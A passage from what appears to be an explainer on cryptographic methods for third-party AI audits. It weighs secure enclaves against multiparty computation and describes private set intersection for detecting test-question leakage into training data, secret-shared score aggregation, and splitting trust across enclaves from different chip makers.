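Enclaves prevent much of the cheating that semi-honest MPC allows. Neither side can change a number during the run, because neither can access the enclave's memory. Adding this protection to MPC would increase the data and time required several-fold in some of the measured cases.

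For a test like the one in Singapore, where the prompts are sensitive but not state secrets, the enclave's risks seem acceptable, and MPC would add a lot of time for little benefit. The choice is harder for weapons questions that a government would not let out of its own buildings. For those, relying on a chip whose security outsiders have already broken through physical attacks may be worse than waiting days for MPC to finish a short test.

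### Where MPC could still help

MPC works best when the model is small and each input needs only one pass. The filters that labs put around their models may fit this description. An auditor could test a filter on a thousand secret jailbreak prompts without showing the lab which ones got through. If the filter were the size of BERT-Base and each prompt had 128 tokens, Sigma could send the online data for all thousand prompts in under two and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Several teams have securely run models of this size, but apparently not a lab's actual filter, which could be much larger.

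One-token tests of larger models also have a precedent in Rajore and colleagues' run of Llama2-7B, but no one has demonstrated such a test on a frontier model.

#### Overlap between training and test data

An auditor that wants to know whether its questions have leaked into a lab's training data can check without running the model. It can use private set intersection, a specialised form of MPC in which two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

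In one version, both sides use the same public rule to turn each passage of text into a number, and each picks a secret power. Suppose a passage becomes 5, the arithmetic wraps at 23, the auditor's power is 3 and the lab's is 7:

1. The lab raises every number from its training data to the 7th power and sends the list to the auditor. If the passage is in the training data, the list contains 5⁷, which wraps to 17.
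2. The auditor raises its own number to the 3rd power, which gives 125 and wraps to 10, and sends the 10 to the lab.
3. The lab raises 10 to the 7th power, which wraps to 14, and sends it back.
4. The auditor undoes its own power by raising 14 to the 15th, because taking the 3rd power and then the 15th brings every number back to itself modulo 23. The result is 17, which is on the lab's list, so the passage has leaked.

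With numbers of realistic size, the lab cannot work out the auditor's passage from what it receives, and the auditor cannot read the lab's list. All the questions can share one round trip.

The lab's list would take up 320 terabytes for ten trillion tokens of training data, with a passage starting at every token and 32 bytes per passage. Sending it at 24 gigabits per second would take about 30 hours, but the lab could prepare the list once and use it for many auditors. The method finds only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrased or translated question. A dishonest lab could also leave the incriminating text off its list.

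Web browsers use similar techniques to check passwords against lists of leaked ones, so the cryptography is mature, but there seems to be no published audit of a frontier lab's training data that uses it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how outsiders used PySyft to evaluate a private training set held by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, without seeing the data. This method differs from private set intersection.

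#### Combining scores

Several auditors could test the same model and publish only their combined result, for instance to hide which tests the model failed. Each auditor splits its score into random shares, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Each then publishes the sum of the shares it holds, and these sums add up to the total score. The computation has no multiplications, so it takes only two rounds and a few bytes of communication, even between continents. Labs could use the same method to publish an industry-wide count of safety incidents without revealing how many each had. Employers in Boston have combined pay data with MPC this way, but AI auditors do not appear to have tried it. At least three parties are needed, because with only two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

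#### Splitting trust between enclaves

MPC could also protect against a flaw in one manufacturer's enclave. The auditor and the lab would split their secrets between two enclaves, one on an Intel processor and one on an AMD processor, which would run the model under MPC. An attacker who broke into one would find only random-looking shares. Both machines could be in the same data centre, so each round of communication would take a fraction of a millisecond.

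This arrangement would still require MPC's computation and data transfer, even without the distance. Based on Rajore and colleagues' times for Llama2-7B, a one-token test would take about 230 times as long as in a single enclave. The two machines would also need graphics chips from different manufacturers, since a flaw in Nvidia's chips could otherwise expose both halves. An attack that worked on both Intel and AMD, as the physical attacks of 2025 did, could still defeat the arrangement if the attacker reached both servers. No one appears to have demonstrated this arrangement with a language model.
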